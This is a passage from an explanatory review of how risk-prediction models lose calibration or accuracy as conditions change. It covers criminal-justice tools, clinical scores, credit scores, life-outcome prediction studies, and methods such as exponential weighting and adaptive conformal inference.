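To find out what else had changed, Montana and colleagues retrained the six-feature model on the younger cohort and compared the coefficients, the amounts each feature adds to the log odds of arrest. The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70. That fall alone would turn a 40% risk into about 21%. The coefficients for sex and low self-control hardly changed. However, having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver lowered the predicted odds of arrest in the older cohort (−0.50) and raised them in the younger one (+0.45). Having a single caregiver mattered far more in the younger cohort (0.68, compared with 0.16). Adjusting the intercept therefore cannot fully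 repair the model. Which coefficients shift depends on the other features in the model, so the general finding that the relations between the features and arrest changed is more secure than the reversal for immigrant families.

The evidence on ranking is weaker than the evidence on calibration. Montana and colleagues compared the quarter of the younger cohort that the old models put at highest risk with the quarter chosen by models trained on the younger cohort itself. On average, only 53% of the people in one group were also in the other. The overlap between different methods trained on the older cohort was 65% to 98%, so they infer that social change caused most of the disagreement. But those methods all learned from the same people, so they shared sampling errors that models trained on different cohorts did not. The younger cohort's coefficients were also less precise, with standard errors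 about 1.5 times as large. Two models trained on separate halves of the older cohort would have been a better comparison.

The over-prediction persisted in further tests. It appeared in every racial group, with slopes between 0.45 and 0.60 for the simpler model. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion, made almost no difference. Many real tools rely on criminal records, so the researchers also added arrests at 17 and 18 as a feature and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the over-prediction shrank but did not disappear. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference between the cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing.

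The study covers the general population of one city, whereas tools used by courts usually predict arrests over a shorter period among people who have already been arrested. Over-prediction might be smaller for those tools. But Montana and colleagues note that the tools commonly go ten years or more without an update. New York City used one from 2003 to 2020 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court.

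### Bail decisions in Chicago

Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 2015. Its developers had analysed nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, none of them in Cook County. In September 2017, the county's chief judge ordered judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring defendants back to court and keep others safe. The tool's scores were therefore based on data from before the order.

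The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared the tool developers' figures with Cook County's results from October 2017 to December 2018. In the developers' data, 55% of people with the highest score for new crime were arrested again before trial. In Cook County, 24% of released defendants with that score were charged with a new offence. For violent crime, the rate among those with the highest score was 7% in the developers' data. In Cook County, about 1% of people the tool flagged as high-risk were charged with a new violent crime, compared with about half of 1% of those without the flag. The tool may have kept some ability to rank people, but the probabilities from the developers' data were far too high for Cook County.

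It is hard to say how much of this was drift, because Cook County may have differed from the other jurisdictions from the start. In New Jersey, 14% of released defendants in the highest risk category were arrested for a violent crime, while in Kentucky the figure for flagged defendants was 3%. Judges also kept more than half of Cook County's high-risk defendants in jail until their cases ended. If they released the safest ones, the rate among those released would understate the rate for the whole group.

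Reforms such as court reminders make old risk scores wrong. According to The Appeal, text messages can reduce missed court dates by as much as 25%. If they prevented a quarter of the missed dates at every risk level, a defendant with a predicted 40% risk of missing court would have an actual risk of 30%. If they mainly helped forgetful people, the ranking of defendants would change as well. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst quoted in the article, calls estimates from before such reforms "zombie predictions".

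### Who bears the error

Over-predicting everyone's risk by the same factor does harm when a decision depends on how high the risk is, but not when a court simply detains the highest-scoring tenth of defendants. With a slope of 0.53, a rule to detain everybody with a predicted risk above 30% would in practice apply to people with an actual risk above 16%, so it would mistakenly detain those between 16% and 30%. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, an earlier study of cohorts in Chicago, similarly considers errors in the level of risk more relevant to criminal justice policy than errors in ranking, because the social cost of crime depends on how much of it there is.

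All these people belong to the younger cohort. Someone born in 1995 gets the same score as someone born in 1980 with the same features, although the younger person's risk of arrest may be half as high. Comparing defendants with others their own age would not reveal the mistake, because the whole cohort's scores are too high. A defendant held in jail also cannot show that the prediction was wrong.

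The consequences can be severe. In Cook County, nearly all high-risk defendants went to jail, where about a third had no chance of bail and the others had to pay an average of about $6,000 to get out. Montana and colleagues also list longer sentences and refusals of parole, and warn that these may lead to further trouble with the law and worsen racial inequality. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) points out that criminal records also affect decisions about jobs, housing and professional licences.

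If crime rises after the training period, the scores will be too low rather than too high, and the errors will harm the victims of people whom a court released by mistake. Montana and colleagues note that many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so nobody can know in advance which group the next error will harm. They do not recommend abandoning the tools, because judges who learned from earlier defendants may make the same mistake.

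### Clinical models

Hospitals have followed some models for many years and have usually found that calibration gets worse while ranking accuracy stays about the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of acute kidney injury that researchers trained on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75. But the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

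EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, shows how different kinds of change can combine. The evidence comes from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predicted risk rose because the patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Yet fewer of them died, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. An analyst who looked only at the patients' features would have expected more deaths. The predictions were 1.4 times too high at the start and 2.7 times too high by the end. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without getting steadily worse, so the model could still identify which patients were at greater risk.

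*Developing well-calibrated illness severity scores for decision support in the critically ill* found only 74 deaths for every 100 predicted by an older intensive-care score, APACHE IVa, although the score's AUC was still 0.864. Researchers often disagree about the cause of such errors. Some attribute them to better treatment and changes in how hospitals use intensive care, and others to a different mix of patients. A newly trained logistic regression predicted almost exactly the right total number of deaths but was still miscalibrated for patients at high risk, because a correct average can hide errors in both directions.

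A model's ranking of people by risk does not always stay accurate. *It's about time* (Logeswaran and Oliver, 2025) discusses a model that predicts psychosis in people already known to be at very high risk. Its developers trained it on patients from 1995 to 2014 and tested it on patients from 2016 to 2018. Without updates, it underestimated risk for the sample as a whole but overestimated it for those at highest risk. Its ranking also got worse the further patients were from the training period, though each year had few patients, so the estimates were imprecise. Logeswaran and Oliver add that drift can affect some ethnic groups or one sex more than others, so a model that was equally accurate across groups may become less accurate for some of them.

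*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which a logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods, with a calibration slope of about 1, while models built from decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, found that calibration drifted with every method and that regression models needed more frequent checks than machine-learning ones. Which method stays calibrated longer probably depends on what changes, so a hospital has to test its model on its own recent patients.

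### Credit scores in the pandemic

In 2020 the United States let many borrowers postpone payments, which made clean records less informative because lenders reported these borrowers as if they were still paying. According to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the scores of homeowners who postponed mortgage payments rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 points for other mortgage borrowers. About 8% of borrowers were already behind when they entered the programme, but the article adds that the vast majority were recorded as up to date afterwards.

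Student loans had the same problem. FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume* notes that there were no new late payments on federal student loans while payments were paused, although payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score.

The relation between unemployment and missed payments reversed during the pandemic. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, late payments on mortgages and car loans had risen sharply along with unemployment. This time unemployment rose but late payments on both fell (Federal Reserve, 2021). A model trained on the earlier recession would have predicted a rise in late payments.

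The effect on later lending is harder to measure. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes a considerable increase in credit scores in 2020 and 2021, followed by a rise in late credit card payments from the end of 2021. One would expect this pattern if some borrowers had higher scores than their finances justified. But late payments could also have risen because government support ended, even if lenders had judged every borrower correctly.

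The ranking of borrowers by risk held up better than the link between a given score and a default rate. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals* reports that two widely used mortgage scores kept borrowers in a consistent order of risk through the pandemic. For loans at Freddie Mac, a large American mortgage company, default rates differed between groups of borrowers by a factor of 19.6 under VantageScore 4.0 and 13.9 under the classic FICO score. VantageScore hosts the report on its website, so the comparison between the two scores calls for some caution. The finding that both kept their order is more believable because it also favours FICO.

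*Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* (2026) found similar stability in a national survey of Americans' health spending. A model trained on people surveyed in 2019 predicted who was financially vulnerable because of healthcare costs in 2021 with an AUC of 0.846, only slightly below the 0.862 of a model trained on 2021 data. Poverty, insurance, age and spending on prescriptions were still good predictors. Like the mortgage results, these AUCs measure how well the models ranked people by risk, so the predicted probabilities could still have been wrong.

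Tests on loan defaults outside such a crisis can give similar results. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested three models on borrowers from a later period. Their AUCs were somewhat lower than on borrowers from the original period, but the same model had the highest AUC in both periods.

### Tabular and language models

Newer kinds of model have the same problem. A tabular foundation model learns in advance from many data tables. To score a new borrower, the lender gives the model that borrower's data along with a set of past borrowers whose outcomes are known. A common method is to pick the past borrowers who most resemble the new one.

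The past cases most similar to a person may come from a period when the same features meant something else. *TabDivER* (2026) describes this problem in tests on six large industrial datasets with temporal splits, and tries choosing a more varied set of past cases instead. This raised the AUC of one foundation model from 0.904 to 0.909, but lowered that of another from 0.919 to 0.916. All four figures are high, so a model can rank cases well across a gap in time. Measuring how much accuracy was lost over that gap would also require results from a random split of the same data.

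Language models have a different difficulty because their training text comes from many periods. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six of them, including GPT-5.4, could predict how the people of a country had answered a survey question in a given year. It used 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries, each pair with the same question in an earlier and a later year. The predictions concern populations rather than individuals, but they test whether a model can track changing attitudes.

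The models mostly failed to follow changes in opinion. When a model follows a change between two years, its prediction for each year should be closer to that year's answers than to the other year's. This happened in only 9% to 15% of the pairs where opinion had shifted noticeably, depending on the model. In 80% to 87% of these pairs, both predictions were closer to the same year's answers. The models tended to get the direction of larger shifts right but underestimated their size.

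A test that scored only the most common answer would have missed many of these shifts, just as the AUC misses a fall in everyone's risk. That answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most common answer. Naming the year in the question did not consistently help, so a user cannot rely on a date in the prompt to make a model reflect people's current views.

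## Predicting life outcomes when training and test data share one period

Researchers have trained and tested models on data from the same years for hundreds of personal outcomes, and most of the predictions were poor. This suggests that change over time is not the main reason such outcomes are hard to predict.

### 484 outcomes at age 15

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, and it oversamples births to unmarried mothers. Interviewers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Cantrell and colleagues used more than 15,000 features from the data up to age 9 to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The outcomes included household income, school suspensions and the number of school days on which the teenager ate breakfast.

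The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, combining 2 ways of scaling the data, 10 ways of selecting features and 17 types of model with many different settings. Among so many models, some will do well on any test set by luck. They therefore chose the best model using some of the families and measured its accuracy on others they had not used to train or choose it. They did all this with 2,121 families and kept another 2,121 for a final check.

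Their measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

where *yᵢ* is the outcome for family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the training data. R² compares the model's squared error with the error from predicting the average for everybody. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, *y* is 1 or 0 and the prediction is a probability.

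The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The table shows a few outcomes that were much more predictable. Its last column gives the R² of a simple regression on the single feature with the strongest linear relation to each outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | Chosen model | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
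| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Child has ever been suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Child's average grade | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The most predictable outcomes mostly concern things that change slowly, and interviewers had usually asked about them before. Parents' outcomes were also more predictable than children's, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. This was true even among outcomes that interviewers had measured in earlier rounds. Adults' lives may be more settled than teenagers', although Cantrell and colleagues say their design cannot separate this from other differences.

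The extra modelling added very little. The median gain over the one-feature model was 0.01, and the one-feature model did better for 31% of the outcomes. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was only 0.06. Height had a larger gain of 0.29, but its one-feature model used only the child's sex, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 was enough to match the best model.

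### What a low R² means

A model can have a low R² even if it gives everyone exactly the right risk. In an earlier example, half of the loan applicants had a 5% risk of default and the other half a 35% risk. A model that gave each applicant the correct risk would have an R² of only 0.14, because R² measures how close predictions are to the outcomes, and most of the uncertainty about who defaults would remain.

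Rare outcomes make this worse. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes that differ in frequency. In the training data for an earlier competition on the same families, 6% had been evicted and 21% of caregivers had lost a job. Suppose a model correctly split the families into two halves, one with a 1% risk of eviction and the other with an 11% risk. A charity with money to prevent evictions would find that very useful, but the model's R² would be only about 0.04.

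A median R² of 0.03 means that the models could seldom predict what would happen to a particular family, though they may still have been useful for groups.

### One cohort, measured at the same time

Drift between training and testing cannot explain these low scores, because the training and test families belonged to one cohort and interviewers measured their outcomes in the same round. Even if the relation between poverty at age 9 and suspension at 15 had been different for children born ten years earlier, the scores would have been the same.

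Models in use have to predict outcomes in a later period, so Cantrell and colleagues warn that their own estimates may be too optimistic. Drift between periods can easily cancel the advantage of a weak model. Suppose an outcome happens to 20% of people. Giving everyone a 20% risk has an average squared error of 0.16, and a model with an R² of 0.03 lowers this by 0.0048. If the outcome's rate falls to 10% while the predictions still average 20%, they are 10 points too high on average. That adds 0.01 to the squared error, about twice what the model had gained by giving people different risks.

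Models in actual use also have some advantages. Social services often predict only weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and may have records on far more people. But their records usually contain less about each person, so it is hard to say whether their models would do better overall.

In the Chicago arrest study, the six-feature model's AUC was about 0.06 lower for a younger cohort, but even in the older cohort it was about 0.27 short of a perfect ranking. The comparison is rough because no model can be expected to rank arrests perfectly, so some of that shortfall was unavoidable. The change of cohort mattered far more for calibration.

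### The Fragile Families Challenge

The competition with the eviction data was the Fragile Families Challenge, which used the same study under its earlier name. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 160 teams that tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as going hungry or being unable to pay bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the winners. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

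The teams had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. Salganik and colleagues note that forecasting from the data up to age 9 alone would have been harder. If schools everywhere had started giving higher grades while these children were between 9 and 15, for example, the training outcomes would have included the increase. Someone forecasting when the children were 9 would have had to learn from an older cohort and would have missed it.

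### Irreducible error and learning error

If drift is not to blame, the error must come from somewhere else. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide it into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The left side is the model's expected squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which is how much outcomes vary among people with identical features. No model can reduce it, because a model must give all these people the same prediction. The second term is learning error, the distance between that prediction and the true average for such people. It arises when the researchers have too little data or use the wrong kind of model.

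"Irreducible" here only means irreducible with the chosen features. If some offenders are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to, all the error is irreducible for a model without the feature that separates the two groups, but adding that feature could eliminate it.

To find out why predictions of grades were wrong, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study, deliberately including many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted. One was a girl they call Bella. Her parents had steady jobs and married soon after she was born, and her childhood was happy. After she turned 9, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Her predicted grade average was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but her actual average was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life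 outcomes*).

Nothing recorded by age 9 could have revealed that her father would die. Lundberg and colleagues call this a "consequential intervening event", one of three sources of irreducible error they found. The others are features that nobody measured, such as help from a neighbour, and features that a survey measured too coarsely. In their interviews, they did not find a small set of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

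Such interviews are weak evidence of what caused a child's grades, because almost any teenager with bad grades can point to something that went wrong, and some children who lose a parent go on to do well at school. Bella's story makes it plausible that the death lowered her grades, but 40 stories are not enough to estimate how much of the total error comes from events like this. The formula can't be used to estimate it either, because the true average for children with Bella's features is unknown. Probably no other child in the study had the same values on all 12,942 features.

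### Unforeseen events and stationarity

Bella's life changed a great deal, but the process behind the data could still have been stationary across cohorts. Some children in every cohort lose a parent between 9 and 15. If this happens at the same rate in each cohort and has the same effect on grades, researchers can train a model on one cohort and use it on the next without drift. The model predicts the average grade of children who were like Bella at 9, including those who later lost a parent, so its prediction can be right on average for the group but far too high for Bella.

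The borrower's risk similarly rose and fell between calm and strained periods, although the rules that governed it never changed. Bella's loss is permanent, so her record is not stationary over her lifetime, but a model that compares children of the same age does not require it to be.

Unforeseen events cause drift only if their frequency or effects change between training and use. For example, if an epidemic killed many more parents of children in one cohort than in the previous one, a model trained on the previous cohort would overestimate grades across the whole new cohort.

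The claim that people are unpredictable because their lives change is therefore different from the claim that models fail because society changes. The first fits the results at age 15, but the second cannot explain them. A school system can correct for drift by retraining its model on recent children, but retraining would not have given it any information about Bella's father.

### Births in the Netherlands

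Learning error can be large in a survey of a few thousand families. It shrinks with more cases, while irreducible error stays the same. Adding features can lower irreducible error but gives the model more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000, a linear model that also included every pair of features would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

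*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with far more data. Its 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020. One part used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers on the whole population of that age, with about 4 million people for training. The registers covered family, work, income, education and housing, mostly since the mid-1990s.

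The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
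| F1 of a simple model with age, sex, partner, children and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 of a simple model with stated intentions only | 0.64 | not available |

The comparison with the simple demographic model overstates the teams' advantage. That model predicted a child only for people with a predicted probability above 50%, while several teams adjusted their threshold to get the highest F1. About 15% of people in the registers had a child, so predicting a child for everyone would give a precision of 15%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.26, which is higher than the demographic model's 0.19.

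A better benchmark for the survey models is a single survey question, which asked people whether and how soon they intended to have a child. Only 38% of the models predicted better than the answers to this question. The registers contain no such question, which probably explains much of their disadvantage. The F1 scores of the two parts are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

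The register model's F1 was 0.50 when the researchers trained it on a sample as small as the survey's, and it improved very little beyond about 100,000 people. So a shortage of cases is not the main problem. The five best register models also made many of the same mistakes, and all five missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

Some of the remaining error comes from the biology of conception. Suppose a couple starts trying for a child in January 2021 and has a constant 5% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth. To have the child by the end of 2023, they must conceive within about 27 months, and they have a 25% chance (0.95²⁷) of not doing so. Even though their situation didn't change, nobody could have known in 2020 whether they would have a child in time.

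Sivak and colleagues simulated chance events such as miscarriages and failed contraception for a whole population. Even someone who knew everyone's age, partner and intentions would have reached an F1 of only about 0.88 to 0.96 on the register task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, because in the simulation nobody changes their mind, every couple that wants a child starts trying at once, and single people never have children. The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 is therefore due partly to break-ups, job losses and changes of plan, as well as to information that the registers lack.

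As in the American study, drift cannot have affected the test, because the organisers divided households at random and took everyone's outcomes from the same three years. Participants could learn from births in 2021 to 2023 among the training households. A Dutch ministry that wanted these predictions at the end of 2020 would have had to learn from births in earlier years. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating the competition with later cohorts, which would show whether the patterns last.

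### Models that read life histories as sequences

Most of these models treat a person's history as a row in a table, which can lose the order and timing of events. Several newer models use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and treat a life as a sequence of events, like the words in a text.

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish records of health, work, income and residence from 2008 to 2015. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, which was trained on the diagnoses of about 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British health study. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained first on ordinary text and then on the written-out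 life histories of about 52,000 people in a German survey.

| Model | What it predicted | Result | Baseline | Tested on a later period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Whether Danes aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years from January 2016 | Correlation score of 0.41 | Life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks, which life2vec beat by 11% | No |
| Delphi-2M | Which of more than 1,000 diseases a person would get, and death | Average AUC of 0.76 | Age and sex alone, for an AUC of about 0.5 | Yes, July 2020 to July 2022 |
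| LifeSentence | A person's next life event and their age at the time | Both right in 35.3% of cases | Decision trees, 15.0% | No |
| Adapted life2vec and a language model | Births in the Dutch registers | F1 of 0.57 for each | Decision trees, 0.59 | No |

Savcisens and colleagues present their results as evidence that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible" with sufficiently detailed data, in contrast to the Fragile Families Challenge. Their score is a correlation between predicted and actual deaths, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so 0.41 is well short of perfect. In the Dutch competition, an adapted version of life2vec did slightly worse than decision trees. Different data may explain this. The Danish records included diagnoses, which are informative about early death, and life2vec did better for people with more health events. The Dutch organisers left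 out medical records for privacy reasons. Everyone in the Danish test had the same four-year outcome period, so the test did not measure how well the model would predict deaths in later years.

Most of LifeSentence's advantage is in timing. It predicted the right type of event in 61.6% of cases, only slightly more than the 58.2% for decision trees. Some events are also easy to predict because they follow rules. For example, the end of military service almost always follows its start, and the researchers assigned retirement at 67 to anybody without a record of retiring earlier. Liu and colleagues report similar accuracy for people born in every decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, but they split people at random between training and test data, so the model was trained on others born in each of those decades. They acknowledge that it produces a single future for each person without calibrated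 probabilities, so nobody can use it as it stands to estimate a risk.

Death appears much more predictable when the prediction is made close to the event. Delphi-2M predicts death as the next recorded event with an AUC of 0.97, helped by diagnoses that doctors often make shortly before death. By contrast, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* describes attempts to predict age at death from basic social and demographic facts. The best R² was 0.013, and most predictions fell between 76 and 82.

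Delphi-2M's average AUC for all diseases falls to 0.70 when the prediction is made ten years ahead. Shmatko and colleagues also used the model to simulate people's futures from age 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% when they used only age and sex. After twenty years the figure was below 14%, so most of the advantage had gone. This decline could occur without any drift, because more events that nobody could foresee at 60 can happen over twenty years.

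Delphi-2M is the only one of these models whose developers tested it on a later period. They trained it on records from before July 2020 and followed 471,057 participants for two more years, with similar results. This is good evidence that its ranking of people by risk held up over a short gap, even during the pandemic. However, most of these participants had also been in the training data, and two years is a short test for a model that simulates the next twenty. A stable AUC also would not show whether a disease had become more or less common since the training period.

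## Estimating a risk that changes

A lender can estimate a borrower's risk without assuming that it is constant, but every method either assumes that something else is constant or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Forgetting old months

The simplest method keeps a single number and corrects it after every month:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × outcome

A missed payment again counts as 1. The rate of forgetting, λ, is the fraction of its remaining weight that each outcome loses every month, so statisticians call this exponential weighting. The table shows how a borrower's estimate changes from a starting value of 5%.

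| Event | Estimate, λ = 10% | Estimate, λ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Payment made | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Payment missed | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| Payment missed | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| Payment made | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Twelve more payments made | 5.8% | 6.7% |

With the faster rate, an outcome loses half its weight in under seven months. If her risk is a constant 5% and her months are independent, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average over 19 months, with a typical error of 5 points. The slower rate reduces this error to 2.2 points, but two missed payments in a row hardly move the estimate. This is the same trade-off as with the window. Using a fixed λ also means assuming that old evidence goes out of date at a constant rate.

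*Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) relaxes this by giving each event its own rate, which rises when recent counts suggest a change and then falls again. In tests on data such as commands typed into Unix computers, the flexible rates adapted faster without making the estimates much noisier. Madani prefers a method that gets close to the true probability after ten occurrences of an event to one that needs a hundred. That suits typed commands, but a borrower with a 5% risk of missing each monthly payment would take nearly 17 years, on average, to miss ten.

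### Modelling how the risk moves

A lender can also model the change itself. The borrower with calm and strained periods has a risk of 2% when calm and 30% when strained. Each month, she has a 2% chance of switching from calm to strained and an 8% chance of switching back. The lender cannot see which state she is in, but it can estimate the probability that she is strained and update that estimate in two steps.

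1. Use the latest outcome. Before any data, she has a 20% chance of being strained and a 7.6% risk of missing a payment. If she misses one, the chance that she was strained rises to 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.076, or 79%.
2. Allow for a switch before next month. She may have recovered, so the chance that she will be strained is 73%, and her risk is about 22%.

For the record in the table, this model's estimate goes from 7.6% to 6.4%, 21.1%, 27.0% and 24.1%, then falls to 4.0% after twelve more payments. It rises and falls faster than the estimates made with either rate of forgetting because the model includes the two levels her risk moves between.

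In a change-point model, the risk stays constant until it jumps to a new level. If the chance of a jump is 1% a month, there is a 70% chance that an outcome from three years ago still reflects a borrower's present risk, and a 30% chance for one from ten years ago. Older months count for less, much as they do under exponential weighting, but a cluster of missed payments makes a recent jump more likely, so the model gives the earlier months even less weight. Other models let the log-odds drift by a small random amount each month.

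One borrower's record is far too short to show how often she switches or how large the jumps are. The lender estimates both by choosing the values that make all its customers' records, taken together, most probable. It can also let the values differ between people and shrink each person's values towards the average, as with credibility weights.

The lender no longer has to assume that her risk is stationary, only that the rules governing how it changes are. Suppose a recession raises everyone's monthly chance of becoming strained from 2% to 4%. For a borrower with a long clean record, the old model gives a risk of 3.6%, while the correct figure is 5.2%. The lender could make the chance of strain depend on unemployment, but that relationship can change too, as it did in the pandemic. Adding more customers to the data helps little, because they all live through the same few recessions.

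Scotland's emergency-admission score is good evidence that rules for predicting risk from past records can last for a while. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) used health records of about 4.8 million people to predict who would have an emergency admission or die within a year. They trained one version of the model on data up to May 2014 and applied it, without retraining, to people's updated records until May 2017. It ranked people as well at the end as at the start. When they instead calculated each person's score once and kept it, the scores gradually became less well calibrated and ranked people less accurately. Very high scores tended to be temporary. Over these years, then, people's circumstances changed faster than the relation between their records and their risk.

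The patterns that predict a single person's risk may be less stable. *AI Health Coach Prototype and Personalized Pathophysiological Hypotheses* describes a model that predicts one patient's pain flares from the patient's own data. For knee pain, it predicted two of the four flares in the original test period and one of the next four. A difference of one flare could easily be due to chance, but another possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the relation between stress and pain changed.

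In *Human-Oriented World Model*, Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026) propose combining shared rules of change with a personal state and a personal history, but this is still a concept without results. They point out that when someone repeatedly departs from the model's predictions, either the estimate of their present state or the model of how they change may be wrong. A lender who sees four missed payments has the same problem, because the borrower may be in an ordinary bad spell or may have become more prone to bad spells.

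### Competing with the best of several rules

Online learning makes no assumption about the process that generates the data. The forecaster starts with a set of prediction rules and tries to do nearly as well as the rule that turns out best on the actual record. The forecaster's shortfall relative to that rule is called regret.

Suppose three rules put the borrower's risk of missing a payment at 5%, 10% and 30% every month. The forecaster starts with equal weights and predicts the weighted average, 15%. After each month it multiplies every rule's weight by the probability that rule gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If she pays in the first month and misses the next two payments, the forecasts for months two, three and four are 13.6%, 21.4% and 26.8%.

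If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the regret with *N* rules cannot exceed ln *N*, which is about 1.1 for three rules. This is because the combined forecasts give the whole record a probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the rules give it, and this average is at least 1/*N* of the largest. The bound holds for any sequence of payments, even one designed to defeat the forecaster.

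However, the guarantee is only relative to the rules, which may all be bad. For the borrower who alternates between paying and missing, the best of the three rules is 30%, and the forecaster will settle on it even though her pattern shows with certainty whether she will pay next month. The forecaster's probability can also be inaccurate when one of the rules is good. If a borrower's risk is really 5%, a forecaster who said 10% every month for three years would on average be only 0.6 behind the 5% rule by the end, well within the limit of 1.1.

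If risks change, it makes more sense to compare the forecaster with a sequence of rules than with a single rule. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call the first comparison dynamic regret and the second static regret. Over 36 months there are 210 ways to use one of the three rules and then switch once to another, so a forecaster that averages over all of them has a regret of at most ln 210, or about 5.3. This is a weak guarantee for one borrower, because even somebody who knew that the risk was a constant 5% would expect a total loss of only 7.1. Across 10,000 borrowers a regret of 5.3 is negligible, but the comparison is then with rules that did well for the lender's customers as a whole.

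### Adaptive conformal inference

A lender sometimes wants a range instead of a probability, such as one that will contain the borrower's balance on the due date 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such a range from past errors. If 90% of earlier predictions were within $400 of the actual balance, the range is the new prediction plus or minus about $400. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable.

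Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption and adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the intended share of misses, here 10%, and let α*ₜ* be the share of past errors that the range in month *t* leaves out. Then

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + η(α − err*ₜ*)

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the balance fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès set the step size η to 0.005. A miss then lowers α*ₜ* by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α*ₜ* stays level only if one range in ten misses.

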